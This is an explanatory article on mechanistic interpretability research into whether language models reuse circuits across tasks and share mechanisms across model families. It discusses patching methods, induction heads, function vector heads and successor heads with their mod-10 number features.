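# Circuit reuse and universality: whether language models use the same mechanisms across tasks and model families

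## What it means for a mechanism to be reused or universal

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour through the computations inside it, much as a programmer might work out what a compiled program does by studying its machine code. Most of its results on language models are case studies, in which a researcher traces one narrow behaviour of one model, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, to a small set of internal parts. Such a finding may not extend to other behaviours or models. Circuit reuse concerns whether the parts behind one behaviour also contribute to others in the same model. Universality concerns whether a mechanism found in one model also appears in models of another size, from another training run or from another developer.

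### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table gives each token a vector (a list of numbers), and the model carries one vector per token position through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. Each component of the model reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original embedding and every component's output so far, and a component in layer 2 can feed one in layer 9 directly.

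Attention heads are the components that move information from earlier token positions to the current one. Each head has two separable halves. The query-key half compares the current position with itself and each earlier one and produces a set of weights, Aᵢⱼ, which say how much position i draws on position j and which sum to 1. The output-value half, a matrix W_OV, fixes what the head writes once it has settled on a position. Together:

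output at position i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_OV · xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j. Two heads can thus copy in exactly the same way and still look in different places. The heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs simply add up.

After the attention heads, each layer has an MLP block, a feed-forward network that processes each token position separately. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the residual stream at the last position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most likely next token.

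A large share of the case studies use GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, or 144 in total. Researchers label heads by layer and index, counting from zero, so head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. Newer models have more parts, but still a manageable number. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) counted a total of 234 heads and MLP blocks in Google's Gemma 2 2B and 1,188 in Alibaba's Qwen3 4B.

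### Circuits and how researchers find them

The word "circuit" comes from work on image-recognition networks. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used it for a subgraph of a network whose nodes are features and whose edges are the weights between them. A feature is a direction in the network's activations that responds to a recognisable property, such as a curve. Work on language models mostly uses a coarser unit. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a circuit is the subgraph responsible for some behaviour, and its nodes can be whole components, such as attention heads. The paper's circuit for picking the recipient's name in sentences about giving contains 26 of GPT-2 small's attention heads.

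Researchers find a circuit by changing something inside the model and seeing how its answer changes. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) explains this with a pair of inputs. Both open with "Matthew and Robert had a lot of fun at the school". Input A continues "Robert gave a ring to", and the right next word is Matthew. Input B continues "Matthew gave a ring to", and the right next word is Robert. A convenient score is the logit difference, here the logit for Matthew minus the logit for Robert, which should be positive on A and negative on B.

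In activation patching, researchers run the model on A and save the output of every component. They then run it on B, but replace the output of one chosen head with the output saved from A, let the run finish, and read the score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score is +4 on A and −4 on B, and that patching one head raises the score on B to +1. The patch has moved the score five-eighths of the way from Robert to Matthew, so the head carries information about who is giving the ring, or something the model has computed from it.

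Researchers can also copy in the other direction, from B into A. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that this is a different test. Copying from A into B tests whether a component's output is enough to restore A's answer, while copying from B into A tests whether A's answer depends on that output. If the answer needs two heads together, restoring one alone does nothing, but spoiling either one breaks the answer. If either head is enough by itself, restoring one brings back the answer, but spoiling one does nothing. A researcher who runs only one of the tests can therefore miss half of a circuit.

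The choice of inputs matters as much as the direction. A and B differ in one word but share their grammar, their pair of names and the fact that a person's name should come next. A component that establishes that a name should come next therefore gives the same output on both, and patching it changes nothing, even though it may be indispensable to the task. A circuit is always specific to a particular contrast, so a comparison of two tasks' circuits should take into account the contrast used for each.

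Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, shows whether a head affects the output directly or through other heads, which activation patching cannot do. To measure the effect of a head *s* on a later head *r*, the researcher runs the model on A and on B and saves both runs. In a third run, on B, the researcher replaces the output of *s* with its saved value from A, holds the other later components at their saved B values, and lets only *r* recompute. In a fourth run, also on B, the researcher inserts the new output of *r* and lets everything after it recompute. Any change in the score must then come from the effect of *s* on *r*. In practice, both Wang's and Merullo's groups let the MLP blocks recompute as well, so a "direct" path between two heads may pass through MLP blocks. Researchers find the circuit by repeating this process backwards from the logits, first identifying the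 heads that affect them and then the heads that feed those heads.

Ablation is a blunter method that removes a component's contribution altogether. The simplest version sets the output to zero, but Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it, perhaps because later components rely on the average value as a baseline. They instead replaced each output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar. Ablating everything outside a circuit tests the circuit's faithfulness, meaning how closely it reproduces the full model on its own. Ablation can also make components look less important than they are. When Wang and colleagues removed the heads that normally copy the name, backup heads that had been idle started copying it instead.

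Patching components one at a time requires a separate run of the model for each, so large studies approximate it with gradients. To estimate how much a swap would change the score, they multiply the difference between a component's outputs on the two inputs by the gradient of the score with respect to that output. A common variant, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs and estimates the effects of all components at once.

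### The universality hypothesis

Olah and colleagues proposed universality as the last of three claims that they labelled speculative: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They had found curve detectors, and detectors for a boundary between fine and coarse detail, in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four image networks of different design. They called this evidence anecdotal. Better evidence, they said, would establish that the same features, and not merely correlated ones, form in many models, and then show that the same weights connect them in each. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) applied the hypothesis to language models, as the claim that networks of different architectures and scales form common internal representations.

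*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes strong from weak universality. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim only that models share underlying principles, which each model implements in its own somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. The paper's experiments on small networks that learned to combine the elements of mathematical groups supported the weak claim and were evidence against the strong one.

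The weak form is more plausible but harder to define. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes it as convergence in algorithms or recurring computational patterns, even where the internal encodings differ, but this doesn't specify how similar two patterns must be. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that the hypothesis has never had an operational specification, and proposes counting two models' features as the same if some rotation aligns them. The reason is that, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out, rotating the residual stream along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it doesn't change a model's behaviour. Two models could therefore differ in every number in the stream and still compute the same thing. This criterion is sensible for features, but it does not settle when two circuits are the same.

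### Three questions that need separate answers

*What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that process computer code, observes that most of the literature treats universality as a single yes-or-no question. This problem began with the original wording, in which "across models and tasks" covers two different questions and "analogous" leaves a third implicit.

Within one model, we can ask literally whether the same component plays a causal role in several tasks, because attention head 9.6 is the same head whatever the input. We can't ask this literally across models. Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 3.1 in one model to correspond to head 3.1 in another, even if the models have the same architecture and training data. Heads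 in different models can still share a role, such as "copy the attended token". Trott lists other respects in which they might correspond: their depth in the network, the point in training at which they appear, their relations to other components, and the region of weight space they occupy. Two heads may match in some of these respects but not others.

An algorithm is the sequence of steps from input to answer, and different sets of components can carry out the same steps. A component in one model may therefore have no counterpart in another model that uses the same algorithm.

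An invented example with four models and two tasks shows how these can differ. The ring task is the one with Matthew and Robert. The cup task is to complete "The red cup is Anna's and the blue cup is Ben's. The red cup belongs to" with "Anna".

- Model 1 solves the ring task by finding the name that occurs twice, ruling it out, and copying the other. One head does the copying, and the same head copies the answer in the cup task.
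- Model 2 follows the same steps but has two copying heads, one for each task. Ablating either leaves the other task unharmed.
- In Model 3 no head copies a name. Several heads each bring a fragment of both names to the last position, where an MLP block cancels the repeated name and strengthens the other. That block also finishes the cup task.
- Model 4 has a single copying head for both tasks, like Model 1, but in the ring task the head attends to whichever name came first.

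| | Same component finishes both tasks? | Has a head that copies the attended token? | Rules out the repeated name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Model 2 | no | yes | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | no | yes |
| Model 4 | yes | yes | no |

A search for copying heads would pair Model 1 with Model 4 and miss Model 3, even though Model 3, not Model 4, solves the ring task by the same steps as Model 1. Model 4 would look correct if tested only on input A, where the first name happens to be the right answer, but it still answers Matthew on input B, where that is wrong.

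Whether models share an algorithm also depends on how coarsely one describes the steps. "Rule out the repeated name and output the other" fits Models 1, 2 and 3, but they might differ under a description that also specifies whether the model marks the repeated name by its position or by its identity. Under the coarser description "output the recipient", every model that gets the answer right has the same algorithm, so universality is true but trivial. Two recent papers try to make the comparison more rigorous. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a test for whether two models share an explanation without first finding that explanation. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) looks for small subspaces of a model's activations that are both necessary and sufficient for a task, on the view that an explanation should rest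 on what stays the same across training runs.

### What depends on the answers

Merullo and colleagues describe the pessimistic case, in which a model uses a different mechanism for every task. A list of circuits, one per task, would then be no simpler than the full model, so it would leave researchers no better off.

The description gets shorter when a shared component does the same job in each circuit, so that one account of it serves for all of them. Overlap alone is not enough. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so at most five circuits of 26 heads could be wholly separate, and a sixth would have to share heads with the others even if the tasks had nothing in common. Li and Subramani raise the related concern that a component may be critical for one task only because it is critical for every task, in which case finding it reveals little about how the model does that one.

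Whether mechanisms are universal across models mostly affects where researchers should spend their effort. Gould and colleagues argue that if common representations form across language models and tasks, studying small models and narrow tasks may be the best way to understand large models. If they do not, methods that work directly on large models are more promising. Olah and colleagues thought the study of circuits could survive without universality, but would be a different kind of science. In the best case, they imagined a periodic table of features, which researchers could catalogue once and look up in each new model. If universality were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a handful of socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. They also considered intermediate cases, where some lessons transfer and researchers must learn the others afresh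 for each model.

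## Induction heads and the tasks they serve

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If token B followed token A earlier in a text, the head makes B more likely the next time A appears. Elhage and colleagues described the first ones in 2021, in two-layer models without MLP blocks. Researchers have since found them in models from several developers, and inside larger circuits such as the one that predicts the recipient's name in GPT-2 small. They are therefore a natural first case for studying both reuse within a model and universality across models.

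### How two heads complete a pattern

Suppose that a text contains A B, then some other tokens, then A again, and the model must predict what comes next.

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at the position of B attends one place back, to A, and writes A's identity into the residual stream. The stream at that position now carries two facts: this token is B, and A came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second A looks for a match among the earlier positions. Its query-key half compares the current token with the "preceded by" information that the previous-token head wrote, rather than with the earlier tokens themselves. The best match is therefore at B.
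3. The induction head attends to B, and its output-value half copies B's identity into the stream at the second A. This raises B's logit.

These steps don't depend on which tokens A and B are, so in principle the two heads can continue a sequence that never occurred in training. Because heads in the same layer work in parallel, the two must be in different layers, so an ordinary one-layer transformer cannot form induction heads.

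Models can get this result in more than one way. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, reported evidence of a different mechanism in GPT-2, which adds information about each token's position to the residual stream. The earlier head acts at the second A instead of at B, attending to the first A and copying its position into the stream. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there, which is B. The induction heads have the same role in both mechanisms but rely on different algorithms, so a researcher who looked only for a previous-token head feeding the induction head would miss the second mechanism.

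### Scores for finding induction heads

Researchers usually identify induction heads by what they do. Olsson and colleagues could identify the mechanism from the weights of small attention-only models, but not from those of models with MLP blocks, so they defined an induction head by two properties, which they measured on a random sequence of tokens that appears twice in a row. Because the tokens are random, the model cannot have learned the sequence during training.

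The first property is prefix matching: the head attends to the token that came after the current token last time. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used a sequence of 50 random tokens, r₁ to r₅₀, followed by a second copy, r₁′ to r₅₀′. Their induction score for a head is

average over i of A(rᵢ′ → rᵢ₊₁)

where A(rᵢ′ → rᵢ₊₁) is the attention weight that the head places on rᵢ₊₁ when it processes rᵢ′. They averaged this over 1,000 random sequences. A perfect induction head scores 1, and a head that spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens would score about 0.01.

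The second property is copying, which means the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. A head can have one property without the other. Olsson's group found a few heads in their models with more than 16 layers that attended to the right token but made it less likely.

### The abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues studied how much of in-context learning comes from induction heads. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text without changing its weights. They measured it as the model's loss on the 50th token of a text minus its loss on the 500th. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token. A larger difference means the model gains more from the extra context.

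They studied 34 transformers, each trained once. The small ones had one to six layers, with or without MLP blocks, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, the difference jumped from less than 0.15 nats (units of natural logarithm) to roughly 0.4 within the first five billion tokens of training. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability late in the text as near the start. The difference stayed near that level for the rest of training, in small and large models alike. Induction heads appeared during the same window as the jump. One-layer models formed none, and their in-context learning never improved much.

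*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) examined what determines when induction heads form. It analysed a modified transformer on a minimal task and proved that the model's weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace during training. In the experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of an induction head. The time it took to appear grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the context would delay the head about fourfold, at least in this simplified setting.

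Two things that appear together may have a common cause, so Olsson's group also intervened. They changed the architecture so that each head could blend the key at a position, which is the vector that a query is compared with, with the key at the position before it:

new keyⱼ = σ(α) · keyⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) · keyⱼ₋₁

The head learns the number α during training, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The blend replaces the previous-token head, so a single layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with this change showed the same abrupt improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. The group also ablated heads one at a time in the small models. In the attention-only ones, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads.

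The case for large models was much weaker. The group had no ablations for its full-scale series and only about 15 snapshots of each training run, so they could not tell precisely whether the two changes coincided. They also suggested a rival explanation, that the abrupt change might be the point at which a model first learns to feed one head's output into another, which would produce many other two-step mechanisms alongside induction heads. Large models have more heads available for those other mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues therefore rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only correlational for large ones.

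### Beyond literal repetition

Olsson and colleagues suggested that in larger models the same steps might work on more abstract information as well as verbatim text, so that the head matches something similar to A and promotes something similar to B. They gave three examples from their 13-billion-parameter model. One head mostly repeated text. A second, given the same sentence in English, French and German, attended to the earlier word whose meaning should come next. The third handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is a fruit or an animal. At the colon, about 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the right category.

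All three heads also did prefix matching on random tokens, so this is literal reuse. But the researchers picked these heads by hand and called the examples anecdotal. The translation head also fits the definition of an induction head less well, because its copying score was only 0.20, against 0.89 for the head that repeated text.

Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, looked for reuse in a longer piece of reasoning. They gave Meta's Llama-2 7B puzzles about invented creatures. A puzzle might state that tumpuses are bright, that lempuses are tumpuses and that Max is a lempus, and then ask whether Max is bright. The model wrote out its reasoning, or chain-of-thought, before answering. The group divided this reasoning into ten subtasks of three kinds: deciding which statement to use next, copying a statement, and inferring "A is C" from "A is B" and "B is C".

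The group scored all 1,024 attention heads for each of the three kinds of subtask and found that the three sets shared many heads rather than forming separate circuits. When the group kept only the heads chosen by their scores for inference alone and mean-ablated the rest, the model still got between 88% and 100% of the items it had originally got right, across all ten subtasks.

These figures depend heavily on how the group selected the heads. They set a separate cut-off for each subtask, aiming to keep about 90% of the accuracy, which left 361 to 549 heads in place, roughly a third to a half of the model's heads. They had found that heads with unusually low scores mattered as well as those with high scores, so they removed the heads near the average and kept both extremes.

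Dutta's group also didn't select heads by prefix matching on random tokens. Their "inductive reasoning" heads are those that affect the inference step. The link to induction heads depends on an argument that such an inference requires a model to match a pattern and copy the result. The experiment is decent evidence that Llama-2 7B does not keep separate sets of heads for deciding, copying and inferring, but it is not evidence that a small group of induction heads does all three.

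### Which heads learn from examples

Outside interpretability research, "in-context learning" more often means few-shot learning, in which a prompt contains several worked examples of a task followed by a new case. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a model should answer "late". An induction head that copies literally can't supply this answer, because "late" appears nowhere in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues noted that the two meanings differ and chose the loss measure as the more general one, but later work often cited induction heads as the mechanism behind few-shot learning as well.

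Yin and Steinhardt tested this against a rival candidate, function vector heads, or FV heads. These are heads whose output carries a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite", which researchers can transfer to another prompt. To score a head, Yin and Steinhardt first averaged its output over many prompts for one task. They then took prompts for the same task and shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer showed what the task was. Finally, they replaced the head's output on a shuffled prompt with the saved average:

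FV score = P(right answer, with the saved average inserted) − P(right answer, without it)

A head that scores highly can tell the model what the task is even when the examples don't.

They compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They took the top 2% of heads on each score. The two sets had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. The scores were still related, because in most models a typical FV head had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads.

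This relationship complicates any ablation. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads, as earlier studies had found. But some of the high-scoring heads were also FV heads, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment on 19 tasks, this time keeping any head that ranked in the top 2% on the other score. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing FV heads still lowered it substantially, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing either kind had about the same effect.

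On Olsson's loss measure, however, removing induction heads from the larger models did more harm than removing FV heads, although the difference shrank as the models grew. Much of the apparent contradiction between the two papers therefore comes from using one term for two abilities. The results still weaken the inference from Olsson's small models to few-shot learning in large ones. Yin and Steinhardt also took them as evidence against strong universality, because a mechanism that matters in a small model may matter much less in a larger one from the same series.

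Leaving heads that score high on both measures out of the ablation makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show what the induction behaviour of those heads contributes. Ablating heads in a fully trained model also can't show whether induction heads were necessary earlier in training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared, long before the FV heads did. Many FV heads had high induction scores earlier in training and later lost them, but no head changed from an FV head to an induction head.

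Yin and Steinhardt favored the explanation that induction helps a model learn the more complex mechanism that later replaces it. They also considered that these heads might keep doing induction but take on other work as well, which would lower their induction scores. As evidence against this, they pointed out that removing FV heads with low induction scores still hurts few-shot accuracy. They noted that researchers could test the first explanation more directly by removing induction heads during training and seeing whether FV heads still develop. The first explanation doesn't account for every FV head, since some had low induction scores throughout training.

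### Copying tokens and copying concepts

The standard induction score is also limited by its use of random tokens. These have no meaning as a sequence, so the score mainly detects heads that copy one token at a time. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words or names in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Pythia.

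Their test uses words that the model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt repeats a random sequence that ends in this word, and stops after the second "w". The group patched each head's output at the position just before that "w" into a prompt whose first half contained different tokens, and measured how much this raised the probability of "ax". A head that copies only the next token would raise the probability of "w" but not "ax", so a head that raises "ax" is probably copying the whole word. To find token-copying heads, they made the same patch with random tokens and measured the probability of the next token.

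The two rankings had few top heads in common, and the scores were not correlated. Token heads attended to the next token to copy, as in the standard account, while concept heads tended to attend to the last token of the word, where earlier studies suggest that models gather its meaning. However, a few heads in Llama 2 did some of both.

Feucht's group then ablated each kind of head while the models worked through lists of ten words. Without the token heads, Llama 2 could no longer copy lists of nonsense tokens, but it could still translate words and give synonyms and antonyms. Without the concept heads, it got worse at those three tasks but copied nonsense as well as before. It could copy ordinary English words in either condition, presumably because each kind of head can do this alone. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 behaved similarly. In Pythia, removing the concept heads had the expected effect, but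 the results for the token heads were less clear.

With 32 token heads removed, Llama 2 paraphrased a sentence it was asked to repeat. Llama 3, asked to repeat a short piece of Python code, rewrote a loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

Concept heads sound similar to FV heads, and in both Llama models the same head ranked first on both scores. But patching showed that in translation, concept heads carry a word's meaning while FV heads carry the task of putting it into a particular language. The group copied the outputs of Llama 2's concept heads from a prompt that translated a word from Spanish to Italian into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then gave the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. When they instead patched FV heads between translation prompts, the output language changed but the meaning stayed the same.

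Yin and Steinhardt's induction score would have picked out mostly token heads, so their ablations show that few-shot learning in larger models doesn't depend much on token-by-token copying. A broader kind of induction could still be important. Feucht and colleagues argue that concept heads may be more widely relevant to in-context learning than token heads, although they tested this mainly on tasks with single words.

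*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the idea to "symbolic induction heads" that work on abstract variables. In the invented sequence "red blue red, cup pen", no earlier pair of words predicts the next word, but the pattern first-second-first suggests "cup". According to the paper, heads in earlier layers convert the words into variables, and a symbolic induction head predicts which variable comes next. The symbolic induction heads turned out to be distinct from standard induction heads, and Feucht and colleagues consider them the same as FV heads.

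The word "induction" is now used for heads that match and copy quite different things. They all share a general algorithm, which is to find a similar earlier case and continue in the same way, but they are mostly separate components. The broad usefulness of induction is therefore weaker evidence for reuse than the three heads in Olsson's largest model suggested.

### Where the mechanism breaks down

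An induction head predicts the wrong word when a word is followed by something different from what followed it earlier in the text. Olsson and colleagues tracked predictions on the opening of a Harry Potter novel, in which "Mrs" is followed twice by "Dursley" and then by "Potter". During the abrupt change in training, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter", because they now predicted "Dursley" after "Mrs".

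Rare tokens are more of a problem for the theory. The idealised mechanism treats A and B as arbitrary symbols, so it should work equally well for any tokens. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, tested this across sizes and training stages of the Pythia models. In their basic task, the model sees a random pattern of tokens followed by a target, then random filler, then the pattern again, and has to produce the target. The models could do this, which counts against the view that they only recall sequences from their training data. But they did worse when the pattern consisted of rarer tokens.

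Performance also fell when Niu and colleagues obscured the pattern's statistics. One of their tasks inserts different random tokens into the two copies of the pattern but keeps the same token immediately before the target in both. This would not affect a head that matched only the current token, so success on ordinary repetition probably depends on more than matching a single token.

Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither memorisation nor the execution of an independent symbolic algorithm. But their accuracy results are for whole models and don't show which component fails. One plausible cause of failure is that models have had little training on rare tokens, which makes the tokens' vectors hard for any head to match or copy. Feucht's group guarded against a version of this problem by drawing their random tokens from shuffled real documents, where badly trained tokens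 seldom appear. Another possibility is that models handle rare tokens with a different mechanism, but Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) compared copying circuits for common and rare tokens and found no reliable evidence of this.

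## Successor heads and the number features they read

A successor head predicts the next item in a sequence. When it attends to "Monday" it raises the logit of "Tuesday", and when it attends to "1" it raises the logit of "2". The predicted item may not have appeared in the text yet, whereas an induction head that copies tokens can only predict one that has. Gould and colleagues, who introduced the term, found that one head often handles several kinds of sequence, rather than the model storing each kind in a different place as unrelated facts. They also found successor heads in models of different sizes and families.

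### From "Monday" to "Tuesday"

The mechanism is a short path through the model:

1. The embedding matrix, W_E, turns "Monday" into a vector.
2. The first MLP block, MLP₀, reads this vector and writes a new representation of the token.
3. The head attends to "Monday", and its output-value matrix, W_OV, turns that representation into a vector that favours "Tuesday".
4. The unembedding matrix, W_U, turns the result into logits.

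Gould and colleagues combine these steps into what they call the effective OV circuit:

W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E)

This is a grid with a column for each input token and a row for each output token. The entry in the "Monday" column and "Tuesday" row is the amount the head would add to the logit of "Tuesday" if it attended only to "Monday". Researchers can compute the grid from the model's weights, without running the model on text. An earlier formula from Elhage's group left out the MLP block.

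To check whether the first MLP block was already doing the incrementing, Gould's group took its output in GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B and estimated which next token the model would predict from that output alone. The prediction was the successor less than 1% of the time, and was more often a common continuation, such as "morning" after "Sunday". So the increment happens later in the model, although this test doesn't establish that the head does it without help from other components.

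### The succession score

The group tested heads on eight sequences: numerals from 1 to 200, number words from "one" to "twenty", ordinals from "first" to "tenth", days, months, day abbreviations, month abbreviations, and letters of the alphabet. For each token, they looked up its column in the effective OV circuit and compared the logits of the tokens in the same sequence. The head passes on a token if that token's successor has the highest logit. Its succession score is the proportion of tokens in the dataset on which it passes, and a successor head scores above one half.

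In this invented example, each row gives the logits that a head would add after attending to the day of the week on the left.

| Attends to | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | **7** | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| Tuesday | 0 | 2 | **8** | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | yes |
| Wednesday | 0 | 1 | 2 | **7** | 5 | 4 | 3 | yes |
| Thursday | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | **6** | 5 | 4 | yes |
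| Friday | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | **6** | no |
| Saturday | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | **7** | yes |
| Sunday | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | **4** | no |

The head fails on Friday because Sunday scores slightly higher than Saturday. It also fails on Sunday because the days form a cycle, which makes Monday the correct answer. It passes on the other five of the seven days, so its score for this sequence is 0.71.

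The score doesn't measure the query-key half of the head, so a head could score 1 and never attend to the right token in practice. It also compares only words in the sequence, so the head above would still pass on "Sunday" if it gave "Monday" a logit of 3 and "morning" a 9, as long as no other day scored above 3. And if we count each item once, numerals make up about two-thirds of the dataset, so a head could qualify on numerals alone.

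Gould and colleagues found successor heads in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 families, with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They found none in GPT-2 Large, but did find one in GPT-2 XL, the next size up. Few heads in a model score highly. In Pythia-1.4B, the best head (layer 12, head 0) scored eight times as high as the runner-up, and the group used it for most of their detailed work. Unlike induction heads, successor heads showed no consistent abrupt change during training.

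### Splitting a token into position and sequence

A head could increment many sequences in two ways. It could hold a separate rule for each token, or it could read something that "3", "third" and "March" have in common. The second is possible only if the representation that reaches the head separates a token's position from the sequence it belongs to:

representation of "March" ≈ (third position) + (month)

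Gould and colleagues tested this by training two linear maps on the output of MLP₀, one to extract the position part of a token and the other the sequence part. If the split is real, adding the position part of "third" to the sequence part of "Monday" should give the representation of "Wednesday". On 500 held-out pairs of tokens, the combined vector always decoded to the right token.

They then tried Roman numerals, which the maps had not been trained on. The position part of "VI" combined correctly with the other sequences to give "6", "sixth", "Saturday" and "June". The exceptions were I, V and X, which the maps treated as letters of the alphabet. I is the ninth letter, so combining its position part with a number word gave "nine", and combining it with a month gave "September". These errors support the account, since the maps still extracted a position, but from the alphabet instead of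 the Roman numerals. In an informal test, the position part of "triangle" decoded to 3 and that of "week" to 7.

These results concern the representation, but the successor head didn't always handle the combined vectors correctly. When the group passed them through head 12.0 and checked for the next item, accuracy fell from 100% to 90% on the held-out pairs, and to 12.5% on the Roman numerals. Many of the errors had the right position but the wrong sequence. For instance, combining the position part of "II" with the sequence part of "Monday" gave "Third" instead of "Wednesday", and using "VI" gave "VII" instead of "Sunday". The position map had evidently picked up some information about the source sequence that affected the head's output but not the decoder's. So the model stores position in a form that transfers between sequences, but the linear split doesn't capture everything the head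 reads.

### The mod-10 features

To find out what the position information consists of, the group trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of MLP₀. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a larger set. Researchers hope that each feature will match one recognisable property. For each numeral, the group found the feature whose removal most reduced the probability of the successor.

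On average, 58.5% of the numerals with a given last digit shared the same most important feature. The group took these as ten "mod-10" features, f₀ to f₉. For example, f₂ stands for "2", "32" and "172", and also for "second", "February" and "twelve". When the group passed f₂ alone through the head, the output raised the logits of numbers that end in 3.

Autoencoders can produce artefacts, so Gould and colleagues looked for the same features in two other ways. First, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the last digit of numerals from 0 to 500. The directions it learned were similar to the autoencoder's, with an average cosine similarity of 0.71 (1 means identical directions). Without further training, the probe also gave the right position, modulo 10, for 94 of 102 examples that were not ordinary numerals, including number words, months and Roman numerals. It failed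 on January, December, Friday, Saturday, Sunday, V, X and XV. Second, they ablated individual neurons in MLP₀. Of the 16 that mattered most for incrementing numerals, the largest group responded in a pattern that repeated every ten numbers.

The mod-10 probe got four days and ten months right. The mod-7 probe, which matches the length of the week, got every day wrong, and the mod-12 probe, which matches the number of months in a year, got only eight months right. This suggests that months partly reuse the structure of decimal numerals. The results don't rule out a separate cycle for days or months, because all the probes were trained on numerals and could only find structure that days and months share with numerals.

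The strongest evidence that the head uses these features came from editing them. To turn "fifth" into "seventh", the group computed

MLP₀(W_E("fifth")) − k·f₅ + k·f₇

where k sets the strength of the edit. If the head reads position from these features, it should now favour "eighth", and it did. When the new digit was higher than the old one, edits of this kind worked in 89% of cases for the numerals from 20 to 29, and in 53% for months.

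Edits to a lower digit mostly failed because successor heads favour everything later in a sequence over everything earlier, and this "greater-than bias" outweighed the edit. In the twenties, about two-thirds of the downward edits gave an answer that was ten too high. The mod-10 features don't show this bias when passed through the head by themselves, and they leave out the tens digit, so the head must get both from other information about the number. The features therefore only partly explain how the head increments numerals and months. They are a poor explanation for days and letters, two of the basic sequences in the dataset, which they couldn't steer at all.

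### Other jobs of the same head

The analysis so far follows a single path through the weights. To see what head 12.0 does in ordinary text, Gould and colleagues took 128 random passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, a large text dataset. At each position they replaced the head's direct contribution to the logits with its average and checked whether the prediction got worse.

Succession was the most common job. It accounted for about 38% of the total loss that the head saved, in contexts such as a list of citations where "2" had appeared and "3" came next. But the head also had three other jobs:

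- In greater-than cases, it favoured a later item that was not the immediate successor, such as "third" after "first".
- In acronym cases, it attended to a word and promoted an abbreviation ending in that word's first letter, as in "Microsoft Test Manager (MT".
- In copying cases, it promoted a token that had already appeared.

With a different form of ablation, the shares were 33% for succession, 11% each for acronyms and copying, and 10% for greater-than. Much of the remaining benefit fitted none of these categories.

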